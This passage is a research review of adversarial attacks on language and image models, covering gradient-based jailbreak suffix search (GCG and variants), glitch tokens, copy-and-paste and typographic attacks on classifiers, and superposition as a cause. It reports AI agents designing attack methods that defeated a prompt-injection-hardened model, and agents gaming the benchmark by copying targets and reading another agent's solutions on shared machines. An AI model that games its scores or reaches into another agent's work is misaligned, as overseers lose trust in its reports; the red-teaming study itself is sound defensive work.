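In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured the quality of the ranking on a harmless task. The task was to find short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For 50 features, they replayed recorded GCG searches, generated new swaps along the way and noted which ones helped.

Cardoso and colleagues found that, within the gradient's shortlist, top-ranked swaps were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, better-ranked tokens helped more often. The gradient therefore seems fairly good at separating promising tokens from unpromising ones, but poor at ordering the promising ones. It also ranked some useful tokens low. When they took candidate tokens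 from the model's own predictions, many of the helpful swaps had poor gradient ranks, and the worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting.

*GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make a model behave erratically, considers only a small neighbourhood of tokens at a time and reports more precise estimates as a result. This fits the toy example, in which the estimate for the distant token was wrong. However, the restriction also limits how far each step can move.

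Noise in the ranking also makes the outcome depend partly on luck. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text on a set of features weighted towards difficult ones. The gap between the best and worst runs was typically a fifth of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. The choice of starting text also matters, as starting from fluent, model-generated text beat starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

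When Mądry and colleagues restarted their image searches, the runs all ended at similar losses. One failed run on text is much weaker evidence that no exploit exists, because another run from the same starting point may well succeed.

Li and colleagues found that an altered gradient can guide swaps better than the true one. Each layer of a language model is made of blocks that calculate a result and add it to their input. The backward pass therefore has two routes through a block, one through the calculation and one that skips it. In most blocks, the two routes' contributions to the gradient partly cancelled. Scaling down the contribution from the calculation raised GCG's rate of exact matches on Llama 2 from 54% to 72%, while scaling down the contribution from the route that skips it cut the rate to zero.

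The true gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes exactly, but every swap in a text search is a larger change. Further tests suggested that a swap's effect travels mainly along the direct route, which would explain why favouring that route improves the ranking. Li and colleagues took the technique from attacks that use a substitute image model, whose gradient is also only an approximate guide. Adding a second technique from the same literature raised the match rate to 87%.

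### Mixtures of tokens

Another way around the problem, called continuous relaxation, is to pretend that a position can hold a mixture of tokens, so that the search can take small steps. The vector at each position, normally a single 1 and many zeros, can then hold any weights that add up to 1, such as 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". The model receives 60% of one embedding plus 40% of the other. The search can use the gradient to shift the weights to 0.62 and 0.38, then recompute the gradient and shift them again, just as PGD adjusts a pixel.

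Like the overwritten activations of a latent space attack, an unrounded mixture is not an exploit, because nobody can type a position that is 60% "cat". At the end, the search has to round each position to one token. Rounding this one to "cat" discards the other 40% of the mixture. With 20 positions, the rounded prompt may be far from the mixture that worked, and the loss can jump.

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, describe two early answers to this:

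- GBDA (2021) treats the weights as probabilities and draws actual tokens from them, using a formula that keeps the drawing step differentiable. It searches for a good distribution of prompts instead of one prompt.
- PEZ (2023) stores continuous embeddings but rounds them to the nearest real tokens whenever it runs the model. It then applies the gradient from the rounded prompt to the unrounded version.

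Neither produced an exact match in the tests by Zou and colleagues, so relaxations seemed unpromising. Later versions did much better. *Claudini*, the study in which AI agents invented search methods, first ran 33 published methods on the harmless task from the start of this section. Each method had to force ten random tokens using a 15-token suffix, with enough computation for very roughly 290,000 evaluations of a seven-billion-parameter model, fairly close to the length of GCG's original run. The table shows the average loss (lower is better) on held-out targets for seven of the methods before any tuning.

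| Method | How it searches | Loss on Qwen-2.5-7B | Average over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers (2019) | Swaps | 12.01 | 8.23 |
| AutoPrompt (2020) | Swaps | 11.67 | 9.24 |
| GBDA (2021) | Mixtures | 11.17 | 11.01 |
| PEZ (2023) | Mixtures | 11.98 | 11.21 |
| GCG (2023) | Swaps | 7.62 | 4.43 |
| PGD for text (2024) | Mixtures | 7.12 | 4.44 |
| ADC (2024) | Mixtures | 8.62 | 4.47 |

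These figures are probably averages per target token, because a model that gave 32,000 tokens equal chances would have a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 for a sequence of ten. If so, a loss of 7.62 means that each target token typically had a probability of about one in 2,000, so even GCG was usually far from making Qwen produce the target sequence.

ADC, which starts with broad mixtures of tokens and gradually forces them towards single tokens, ties with GCG on average. It did better than GCG on Gemma-2-2B (0.27 against 1.78) and worse on Llama-2-7B (6.63 against 4.15), so a comparison on one model can make either method look superior. The test also removed components that some methods use for particular kinds of attack, so a method that scored poorly here may still work well for its intended purpose.

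### What random suffixes can explain

GCG usually produces gibberish, so the search may add little if any string of random tokens can confuse a model enough to make it break its rules. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on requests that the models were supposed to refuse. For each request, the researchers filled the suffix with random tokens instead of searching for them.

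Random suffixes succeeded 5.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 49.4% and 17.2% for GCG. On a second set of requests, random suffixes succeeded 1% of the time on the Qwen model and 6% on the Llama model, compared with 60% and 21% for GCG. Random tokens therefore account for very little of GCG's success on Qwen2.5-3B and a larger part of it on Llama 2, where GCG was much weaker. On the newer Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 5% of the time on one set of requests and never on the other.

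This control doesn't show how much of the success comes from the gradient. GCG uses the gradient to propose swaps and the exact loss to choose between them, while a blind suffix uses neither. Testing random proposals with exact selection would separate the two effects, but Ciosek and colleagues note that they didn't do this. *Claudini* comes closer. Its random-token comparison included methods that choose by exact loss without using gradients, and the best of these averaged 10.5, against 4.4 for GCG.

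The same experiments also showed that a rough substitute for the gradient can supply the proposals. Ciosek and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass, so the search needs no backward pass. GCG with predicted gradients succeeded 50.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B and 19.4% on Llama-2-7B, about as often as with real gradients, and produced successes roughly twice as fast. The formula still needs white-box access because fitting it requires real gradients and using it requires internal states. The result fits the finding that GCG needs only a decent shortlist, because it then tests the candidates exactly, which corrects their order.

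### Agents that design the search

GCG has more than 30 published variants, each of which adjusts the ranking, the sampling or the schedule. *Claudini* tested whether AI agents could improve on all of them. An agent received the code and scores of the 33 published methods and a fixed compute budget for each test. It repeatedly read earlier results, proposed a new method, coded and ran it, and studied the outcome. The agent wrote only the algorithms that search for suffixes, not the suffixes themselves.

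Random targets suit this purpose because they contain no pattern to exploit, so a method's score depends mostly on how well it searches. If the target were a common phrase, a method might score well by finding words associated with it.

The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, ran 100 experiments. It worked on Qwen-2.5-7B first, then moved to Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B as progress stalled. For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, to run 100 trials on each of the 25 strongest published methods. On the training targets, the agent's sixth version beat the best result from those 2,500 trials.

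Its best version, the 82nd, reached a loss of 0.26 on new random targets for Qwen-2.5-7B. The conventionally tuned baseline with the best training score reached 2.45. If the loss is averaged per token, the typical probability of each target token was about 9% with the baseline and about 77% with the best version. Optuna's tuning also overfitted, since the loss on its training targets kept falling after the loss on new targets had stopped improving.

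That comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage. Another tuned method reached a loss of 2.24 on the same model, and the average losses over all five models were 1.85 for the agent's method and 2.51 for the best tuned one. On Llama-2-7B, the agent's method scored 4.49, worse than both tuned GCG (3.05) and GCG as published (4.15). Two of the five models were not used to develop the agent's method. On one of them, Llama-3-8B, its loss was 0.77, much lower than the best tuned baseline's 2.01. On the other, Gemma-2-2B, its loss was 1.41, much higher than the 0.27 that ADC achieved untuned.

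Results were clearer on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection by ignoring instructions in untrusted text. The researchers added untrusted text containing a suffix to 50 ordinary requests and tried to make the model reply with one fixed word. The best methods from Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100% of cases, and the best tuned baseline in 82%. With a tenth of the computation, Opus's best method reached 84% on an eight-billion-parameter version of the model.

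The agent had developed these methods on other models and on random tokens, without working on prompt injection. The suffixes themselves did not transfer. Each search ran on the hardened model with full access to its weights, so the result is evidence that a search algorithm can generalize, not that one exploit works everywhere.

### Where the agents' ideas came from

Most of the agents' progress came from recombining known ideas. The winning method starts from ADC, the mixture search, and adds a mild form of the gradient scaling that Li and colleagues introduced for swaps. It also changes how ADC adds up the losses when it runs several searches in parallel. The agent then adjusted the settings over dozens of versions. Kimi K2.6, an open model run in the same loop, independently found the same central idea and reached a test loss of 0.24, slightly better than Opus's.

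Original ideas were rare, and most were ways to help a search that had stopped improving. One version replaced some of a search's tokens at random after it had gone long enough without improving. Another saved the best mixture found so far and returned to it before replacing tokens at random. Neither beat the recombined method on the random-token task.

The agents did much better with the full library of earlier methods than with only GCG and an internet connection. Opus's best training loss was 0.12 with the library and 2.12 without it, while GPT-5.5's was 1.06 with it and 6.03 without it. Without the library, Opus found one published method online and downloaded a small model to run it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

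They also gamed the score. The ten-token target fit inside the 15-token suffix, and language models readily repeat text. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 began copying the target into the starting suffix. Its test loss of 0.04 was the lowest of any agent's, but it came from exploiting the task rather than from a better way to search. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison. On the hardened model, that version did worse than the tuned baselines.

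In the run with only GCG to start from, the GPT-5.5 agent discovered that a Claude agent was using the same computers. It looked up Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from a point before this happened. Both episodes would have looked like progress if no one had been watching.

*Claudini* calls its results a lower bound on what research agents can do. Its setup made the agent run a complete search to test each idea, whereas a human researcher would stop halfway, look at what had gone wrong and try something smaller. The lack of originality may therefore be due more to the setup than to the agents. This explanation is plausible but untested. Two different agents settled on the same idea, which could also mean that there is little left to gain from this line of improvement.

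The results are also a lower bound for a reason that doesn't depend on how inventive the agents are. With the same amount of computation on the same model, GCG as published ended at 7.62 and the agent's method at about 0.26. A researcher using GCG alone would have greatly overestimated how hard it was to force random text from Qwen-2.5-7B, and a better method may show that the current figure is an overestimate too. *Claudini* concludes that a new defence should survive attacks designed by agents before anyone accepts the claims made for it.

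## Reading the weights and features to design an input

Gradient search doesn't require understanding the model, and it often finds exploits that no one can explain. A researcher with white-box access can also study one part of the model, work out what it responds to, and build an input that takes advantage of it. If this succeeds, the researcher can explain why the exploit works, and the explanation may help researchers predict others.

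### Tokens the model barely met in training

Developers usually set a language model's vocabulary of tokens before training, by counting which strings of characters are common in a large collection of text. If they then train the model on a different collection, some tokens may hardly ever appear in it. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a token in the vocabulary shared by GPT-2 and GPT-3.

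Anyone with a model's weights can pick out the tokens neglected in training without running the model, because their rows in the embedding table look unlike the rest. Looking up a token uses only that token's row, so only that row receives a gradient. The row for a token that never appears therefore stays near its random starting value, apart from any shrinking that training applies to all the weights. Some models also use the same table to score the next token. In those models, an unused token is always a wrong answer, so training pushes the rows of all unused tokens in much the same direction.

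Rumbelow and Watkins found these "glitch tokens" by accident in January 2023, while grouping the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, into clusters of related tokens. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* reports that the same odd tokens kept appearing nearest the centres of these clusters, and that they were also the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

Prompts containing these tokens made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave erratically, and one token reliably produced an insult. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3's replies vary at a setting where they should always be the same. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, but its failure on these tokens was found through the embedding tables of two open models.

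Land and Bartolo turned this accident into a procedure in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). They used the weights to rank tokens by how under-trained they looked, then prompted each model with the most suspicious ones to see which it mishandled. The confirmed tokens typically made up about 0.1–1% of the vocabulary, or roughly 50 to 500 tokens in a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's. Candidates found in open models again carried over to closed ones.

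### Pasting one picture into another

Researchers can read an image classifier through the units in the middle of the network, often called neurons. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped what InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, had learned to detect. They ran a million photographs through the network, recorded the activations at one random spot in each, and grouped similar activations together. For each group, they used gradient search to create a picture that would produce the group's average activations, a technique called feature visualisation. They also estimated which labels each group of activations made more likely.

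When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one of the pictures on the shark side looked like a baseball. They concluded that the network used one detector for both the red stitching on a ball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and pasting in a larger one changed it to "baseball".

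Carter and colleagues then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches produced the intended wrong label in about two out of five images, or one in two with the best corner and size. But these patches had already looked promising. Some pairs of labels yielded no patch to try, and some pictures from the atlas had no effect when pasted in, so the success rate across all ideas drawn from the atlas is probably lower.

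*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) used written descriptions instead of pictures. For each neuron in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, a program searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched the places where the neuron was active. One neuron was described as "water or river, but not blue", and its outgoing weights favoured the label "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the label changed to "grotto". Another neuron contributed to the label "clean room" but also detected ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the label changed to "clean room".

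The blue water also fooled several other networks trained on the same photographs, which suggests that they had all learned the same shortcut from the training data. The igloo worked only on the network that Mu and Andreas had analyzed. They reported individual examples without an overall success rate, and their descriptions matched the neurons only loosely. Even with ten concepts per description, the area that a description and its neuron both covered averaged only about a tenth of the area that at least one of them covered.

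Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the human from the search. Suppose the aim is to make an ImageNet classifier label photocopiers as printers. Their method, SNAFUE, works in four steps:

1. Gradient search creates ten artificial patches that make photocopiers look like printers to the classifier. The search adjusts activations inside an image generator instead of adjusting pixels directly, which tends to give the patches recognisable shapes and textures.
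2. The classifier processes these patches and 265,457 natural images, and the program records the activations just before the output layer.
3. The program shortlists the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the artificial patches. It leaves out any image for which "printer" is among the classifier's top ten labels.
4. It pastes each shortlisted image into 50 pictures of photocopiers and keeps the ten that work best.

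In this example, the method found that pasting a picture of a cat into a photo of a photocopier can make the classifier label it a printer. It also found working patches for all nine earlier copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that Casper and colleagues knew of.

They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of labels that the classifier already tended to confuse. It selected 50,000 natural patches showing something other than the target object, and 6.9% of them worked at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from pictures of the target itself.

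Results were much weaker for unrelated labels. Casper and colleagues tried to make the model mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of traffic object, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian is a realistic danger. Only one natural patch in 1,000 worked at least half the time, whereas the artificial patches from the first step usually did.

### Written labels

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of networks trained to match pictures with their captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same for text, and training brings the lists for matching pairs close together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

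In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied CLIP's neurons using feature visualisation and the real images that activated each neuron most. They found neurons that responded to an idea in whatever form it appeared. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, one neuron responded to pictures of spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and an image of the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and the string "$$$".

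If a written word can activate the same neuron as an object, adding writing to an image should be able to make the model classify it as that object. Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog did make CLIP label it a piggy bank. Handwritten labels often worked too, so an attacker could use just pen and paper.

In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort added stickers with the correct label to the test images of CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used to test PGD. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. This result doesn't measure the effect of a sticker with the wrong word, but it shows how strongly a written label can influence CLIP's classification.

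It is debatable whether some of these cases are exploits. One photograph shows both an apple and the word "iPod" on a piece of paper, and CLIP has to choose a single caption. Labeling the dog a piggy bank is a clearer failure, because that label is wrong under any reasonable specification.

### From neuron descriptions to whole scenes

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, used neuron descriptions to predict failures in bulk. The main difficulty was working out what each neuron did, because neurons in the version of CLIP they studied have little direct effect on the output. Switching one off also reveals little, since others make up for it. So they traced how each neuron's activity passes through the later layers that move information between parts of the image. Each neuron's effect through these layers was significant for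 fewer than 2% of images and mostly pushed the output in one direction.

CLIP places pictures and text in the same space, so a neuron's direction in that space can be described as a weighted sum of words. One neuron's words included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". Such mixtures are common where a model has more concepts than neurons (superposition), and they suggest which objects the model might mistake for others.

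To make CLIP classify a picture of a cat as a dog, the method takes the 100 neurons that best separate the two labels and lists the words that recur in their descriptions, which might include "elephant". A language model then writes descriptions of scenes containing a cat and some of the listed items, but no dog, and an image generator draws them. The researchers removed by hand any picture that lacked the cat or contained a dog.

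The table shows how many of 100 generated pictures fooled CLIP when it had to choose between two labels, averaged over three runs. The method in the second column uses the words that CLIP's text network places closest to the difference between the labels, without looking at neurons. The method in the third uses neurons, each described by what happens when it is switched off.

| Real object → wrong label | Random neurons | Similar words, no neurons | Neurons switched off | Neurons traced through later layers |
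|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The traced neurons did best in every row, but for birds and horses the results varied so much between runs that the lead could be due to chance. The advantage is clearer for dogs and for ships mistaken for trucks. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest using such attacks to score methods for interpreting networks, because a better account of what a neuron does should predict more failures.

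Most of the pictures failed to fool the model. Some of the failures may have come from the language model, which sometimes left out the object or the suggested words, or from the image generator, which sometimes left things out of the scene. The neurons may also affect one another in ways the method ignores.

### Opponents that can see inside

A player in a game can attack an opponent only by making moves that change the game state the opponent sees, not by editing the opponent's input pixels or tokens directly. Game simulators usually don't pass gradients back from the result to the moves, so the attacker has to learn by trial and error.

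*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that exploits can be found without the weights, by training attackers against fixed opponents in simulated robot games. The attackers' behaviour looked almost random, yet they won reliably after less than 3% of the training steps their opponents had needed. A team that included Gleave later used adversarial play to beat superhuman Go programs.

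Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested whether seeing the opponent's internal state would help. They trained 20 target players for a simulated football game, then trained four kinds of attacker against each:

- A black-box attacker saw only the game.
- A second attacker also saw the target's probabilities for its next action and its estimate of how well it was doing.
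- A third saw the game and the target's activations in the last layer before its output.
- A fourth saw all of this.

All three attackers with inside information beat the black-box attacker. The two that saw the activations did as well after 5 million steps as it did after 50 million, and finished with higher scores.

This is a much looser kind of reading than describing a neuron, because the attacker's network learned to use the activations without anyone working out what they meant. The finished attacker needs access to the target's activations throughout the game, so it can't play against a closed system. Casper and colleagues argue that this favours developers, who can look inside their own models when most attackers can't.

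Elsewhere the benefit was smaller. On GPT-2, attackers that could see the model's activations learned faster, but after 150,000 steps they performed about as well as attackers that couldn't. The attackers also overwrote activations, so what they found doesn't count as an exploit in the sense used here. In a simulated running task, adversarial training with white-box attackers brought no clear improvement over training with black-box ones. For search on text itself, Winninger and colleagues reported in 2025 that targeting internal activations instead of output text was faster on language models of one to three billion parameters.

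### What understanding adds to the gradient

The word "nobody" is a useful test case because three methods found it. Wallace and colleagues used a gradient-based trigger search and found that the word could fool models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Mu and Andreas found it by reading a neuron in a model for the same task. When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model wrongly judged that the sentence contradicted a description of three women preparing a meal. Reading the neuron explained the failure but wasn't needed to find it, because other researchers had already found the word by counting which words went with which answers in the training data.

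Researchers can also find glitch tokens without the weights. Anyone who can prompt a model could ask it to repeat each token in its vocabulary, one at a time, which is tedious but feasible for 50,257 tokens. The embedding table mainly helps researchers choose which tokens to try first. *GlitchMiner*, described earlier, uses gradients to find such tokens. A person reading through the vocabulary might suspect "SolidGoldMagikarp", but would have little reason to predict that the model would respond to it with insults.

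Copy-and-paste attacks are harder to find by brute force. Testing all 265,457 natural images on 50 photographs would take about 13.3 million runs of the classifier for each pair of labels. Casper and colleagues tested only the 300 on the shortlist, which takes 15,000 runs, plus the computation needed to make the artificial patches. Building the shortlist requires both kinds of white-box access, because their method makes the patches by gradient search and then uses activations to match them to natural images.

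Plain gradient search works better if the aim is only to fool the classifier. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial patches, small stickers designed by gradient search, are far more reliable than their baseballs. Fort found that gradient search also outperforms written labels. A slight change to the pixels made CLIP confidently label a frog an automobile, even though the picture carried a sticker reading "frog".

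But a search over pixels is very unlikely to return a baseball, and it gives less information about what else might go wrong. Even when an artificial patch looks like a cat, the classifier may be responding to a faint pattern that people don't notice. If photographs of real cats work too, that explanation becomes much less likely. The finding then also applies to unaltered pictures, including ones that might turn up by accident.

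Some of the exploits would have been easier for a person to guess than others, and written labels were probably the easiest. According to the credits in Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attack after the team discovered that it was using text to classify images. Someone who knew only that CLIP could read might have had the same idea. The connection between a baseball and a shark seems much harder to guess, although Carter and colleagues didn't ask anyone to try. Gandelsman and colleagues came the closest to such a test when they compared their neuron descriptions with words chosen for their similarity in meaning. Those words produced no ships that CLIP mistook for trucks, while the neuron descriptions produced between five and six such ships per hundred pictures.

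Knowing the cause of a failure can also suggest a repair. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) uses CLIP's internal workings to defend it against written labels, with no further training. The defence improved robustness by up to 19.6% on ImageNet photographs with misleading text added, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed high.

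## What inside the model the exploits use

Working out what a neuron responds to can explain a single exploit, such as the blue water that made a scene classifier mistake a swimming hole for a grotto. It doesn't explain why trained networks have so many directions in which small changes to the input greatly change the output. The effect is large because many tiny pixel changes add up, but this doesn't explain why the weights respond to patterns that mean nothing to a person.

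Researchers have two main explanations. According to one, the training data contain faint patterns that really do predict the right label, and networks learn them. According to the other, networks store more features in a layer than it has dimensions, so a change to one feature spills over into others. (Some theorists argue instead that exploits are unavoidable once inputs have enough dimensions, which bears more on how many there are than on what they use.)

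### Patterns that people don't perceive

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many exploits use patterns the network has correctly learned to associate with a label. Training rewards any such pattern, whether or not people can see it. If a faint texture is slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, a network will use it to tell them apart. A small change to the pixels can then add that texture to a photograph of a dog and make the network label it a cat.

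In their definition, there are two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and a feature f is any function of the image that averages zero over the data. A feature is useful if y · f(x) is above zero on average, so that knowing it helps to guess the label. A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker changes every image in the worst way the perturbation limit allows. A useful feature that is not robust is called a non-robust feature.

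To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a new label chosen at random. They used PGD to alter each image slightly until an ordinary trained network gave it the new label. To a person, nearly all of the altered images look mislabelled, with dogs labelled "ship" and frogs labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network from scratch on only these images and their new labels, then tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

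The visible objects in the training set carried almost no information about the labels, so the new network must have learned mainly from the changes the gradient search made. The network could also apply what it learned to unaltered photographs, so the changes contained patterns that occur in real pictures of ships and cats, not just quirks of the first network.

In a second version, each image took the label of the next category on the list, so every dog was labeled a frog and every frog a horse. A network that relied on visible shapes would get nearly every test image wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right. The account could also explain why an exploit found on one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar data would learn many of the same patterns.

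In one of six replies that the online journal *Distill* published that August, Gabriel Goh checked whether visible features had leaked into the altered images. He trained a simple classifier on the random-label set, using only the features of an adversarially trained network, and it classified 23.5% of the test photographs correctly. Some of the 63.3% accuracy therefore probably came from features people can also see. When trained on the second set, the classifier did worse than chance, so leakage can't explain the 43.7%.

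Preetum Nakkiran showed that some exploits do not come from predictive patterns. Nakkiran designed exploits to fool one network and no others, and networks trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this was compatible with their claim, because they had said only that exploits can come from predictive patterns.

Eric Wallace trained a new network only on images that a half-trained network had misclassified, keeping the wrong labels and leaving the pixels unaltered. The new network still classified about half of the ordinary test images correctly. A network's mistakes evidently carry information about what it has learned, even when no gradient search produced them, so the original result is less specific to exploits than it first seemed.

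In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later found that non-robust features helped networks that learn from labels but did little for networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. These features may therefore be closer to shortcuts for one kind of training than to general facts about images.

### More features than dimensions

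The second explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. The activations at one layer form a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. Suppose that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that the activations h are the sum of the features present:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. In two dimensions, two features can be at right angles, so that neither affects the other, but a third must overlap with at least one of them. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so some must overlap, but a later layer can still recover each feature approximately.

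To read feature j, the later layer multiplies h by that feature's direction:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own activation. The rest is interference from other active features. Each one adds its activation multiplied by the overlap between its direction and this feature's direction. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

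The idea that this might cause exploits comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were present. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

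Overlap works well when features are rare, because two overlapping features seldom occur together and the network can filter out a little interference. It works even better in larger spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But an attacker can choose inputs unlike the training data, and so can switch on many features at once that almost never occur together.

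Elhage and colleagues described how this would look in the weights. Without superposition, the rebuilt first feature depends only on the first input, so the multipliers on the inputs are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition they look more like (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …), so an attacker can move the first feature by changing unrelated inputs. In their tests, the attacker could change the input by up to 10% of its average size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They had to calculate the attacks directly from the weights because the network's output units were so frequently at zero that gradient search often had no gradient to follow.

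They were "hesitant to speculate" about how much of this applies to real models, and noted that some good explanations of exploits don't involve superposition.

### Seven classes in two dimensions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into predictions about particular attacks. Their main test used an artificial task in which each input is an amount of evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to squeeze the inputs into a few numbers and work out the answer from those. Simple arithmetic gives the right answer for any set of inputs, so nobody has to judge whether an altered set still belongs to its original class.

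One of their networks had seven classes and two dimensions. Training determines where the seven directions go, but this example assumes they are evenly spaced around a circle. The overlap is 0.62 between neighbours, −0.22 between directions two places apart and −0.90 between directions three places apart.

Take an input with 0.6 for class 1, 0.4 for class 2 and 0.1 for each of the others. The readout formula gives class 1 a score of

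0.6 + 0.4 × 0.62 + 0.1 × (0.62 − 0.22 − 0.22 − 0.90 − 0.90) ≈ 0.69

The same calculation gives class 2 a score of 0.61. The other scores are lower, so the network correctly chooses class 1.

An attacker who wants class 2 has to raise its score relative to that of class 1. Stevinson and colleagues proved that the best way to do this, for a limited straight-line (L2) change to the input, is to change each input i in proportion to

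vᵢ · (w₂ − w₁)

Here vᵢ is the direction the network writes input i into, and w₁ and w₂ are the directions it uses to read the scores for classes 1 and 2. In the trained networks, each class's reading direction was nearly the same as its writing direction, so the formula depends only on the overlaps between classes. The table applies the formula to the example, with the changes rounded.

| Class | Input before | Effect of the input on class 2's score minus class 1's | Change | Input after |
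|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.38 | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.40 | +0.38 | +0.01 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.10 | +0.85 | +0.03 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.10 | +0.68 | +0.02 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.10 | −0.68 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.10 | −0.85 | −0.03 | 0.07 |

Class 2 now scores 0.65 and class 1 scores 0.64, so the network answers class 2, although class 1 still has far more evidence. The biggest changes are to the inputs for classes 3 and 7, which don't affect whether class 1 has more evidence than class 2. The angles between the directions determine every change, although the list of changes looks arbitrary on its own.

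If the attacker could change only the first two inputs, each would have to move by 0.1 to make the scores equal, and by then the evidence for the two classes would also be equal. With seven dimensions, the directions could all be perpendicular and only those two inputs would matter, so the network would change its answer only when the right answer changed.

The example also shows that superposition can produce exploits without any predictive patterns. If the inputs are independent, input 3 isn't even weak evidence of class 2, yet raising it still pushes the network towards class 2. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition might also explain the result from the mislabelled training set. They argue that the altered images contain overlapping combinations of useful features, so a network trained on them learns something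 about ordinary images. This is possible, but they didn't test it.

### Changing the amount of overlap

Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted changes with those that PGD found. The cosine similarity between them averaged 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for thirty in ten and 0.92 for ninety in thirty. Random changes averaged zero. The network calculates its scores using only multiplication and addition, so the formula is the input gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD also follows gradients, so the close match is not very surprising. It confirms that the search works as expected, but by itself it is little evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability.

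The experiments that changed the amount of superposition are better evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no exploit. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Something besides crowding also mattered, because a network with twenty classes in five dimensions, which has the same four classes per dimension, kept 33.5% accuracy under attack. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

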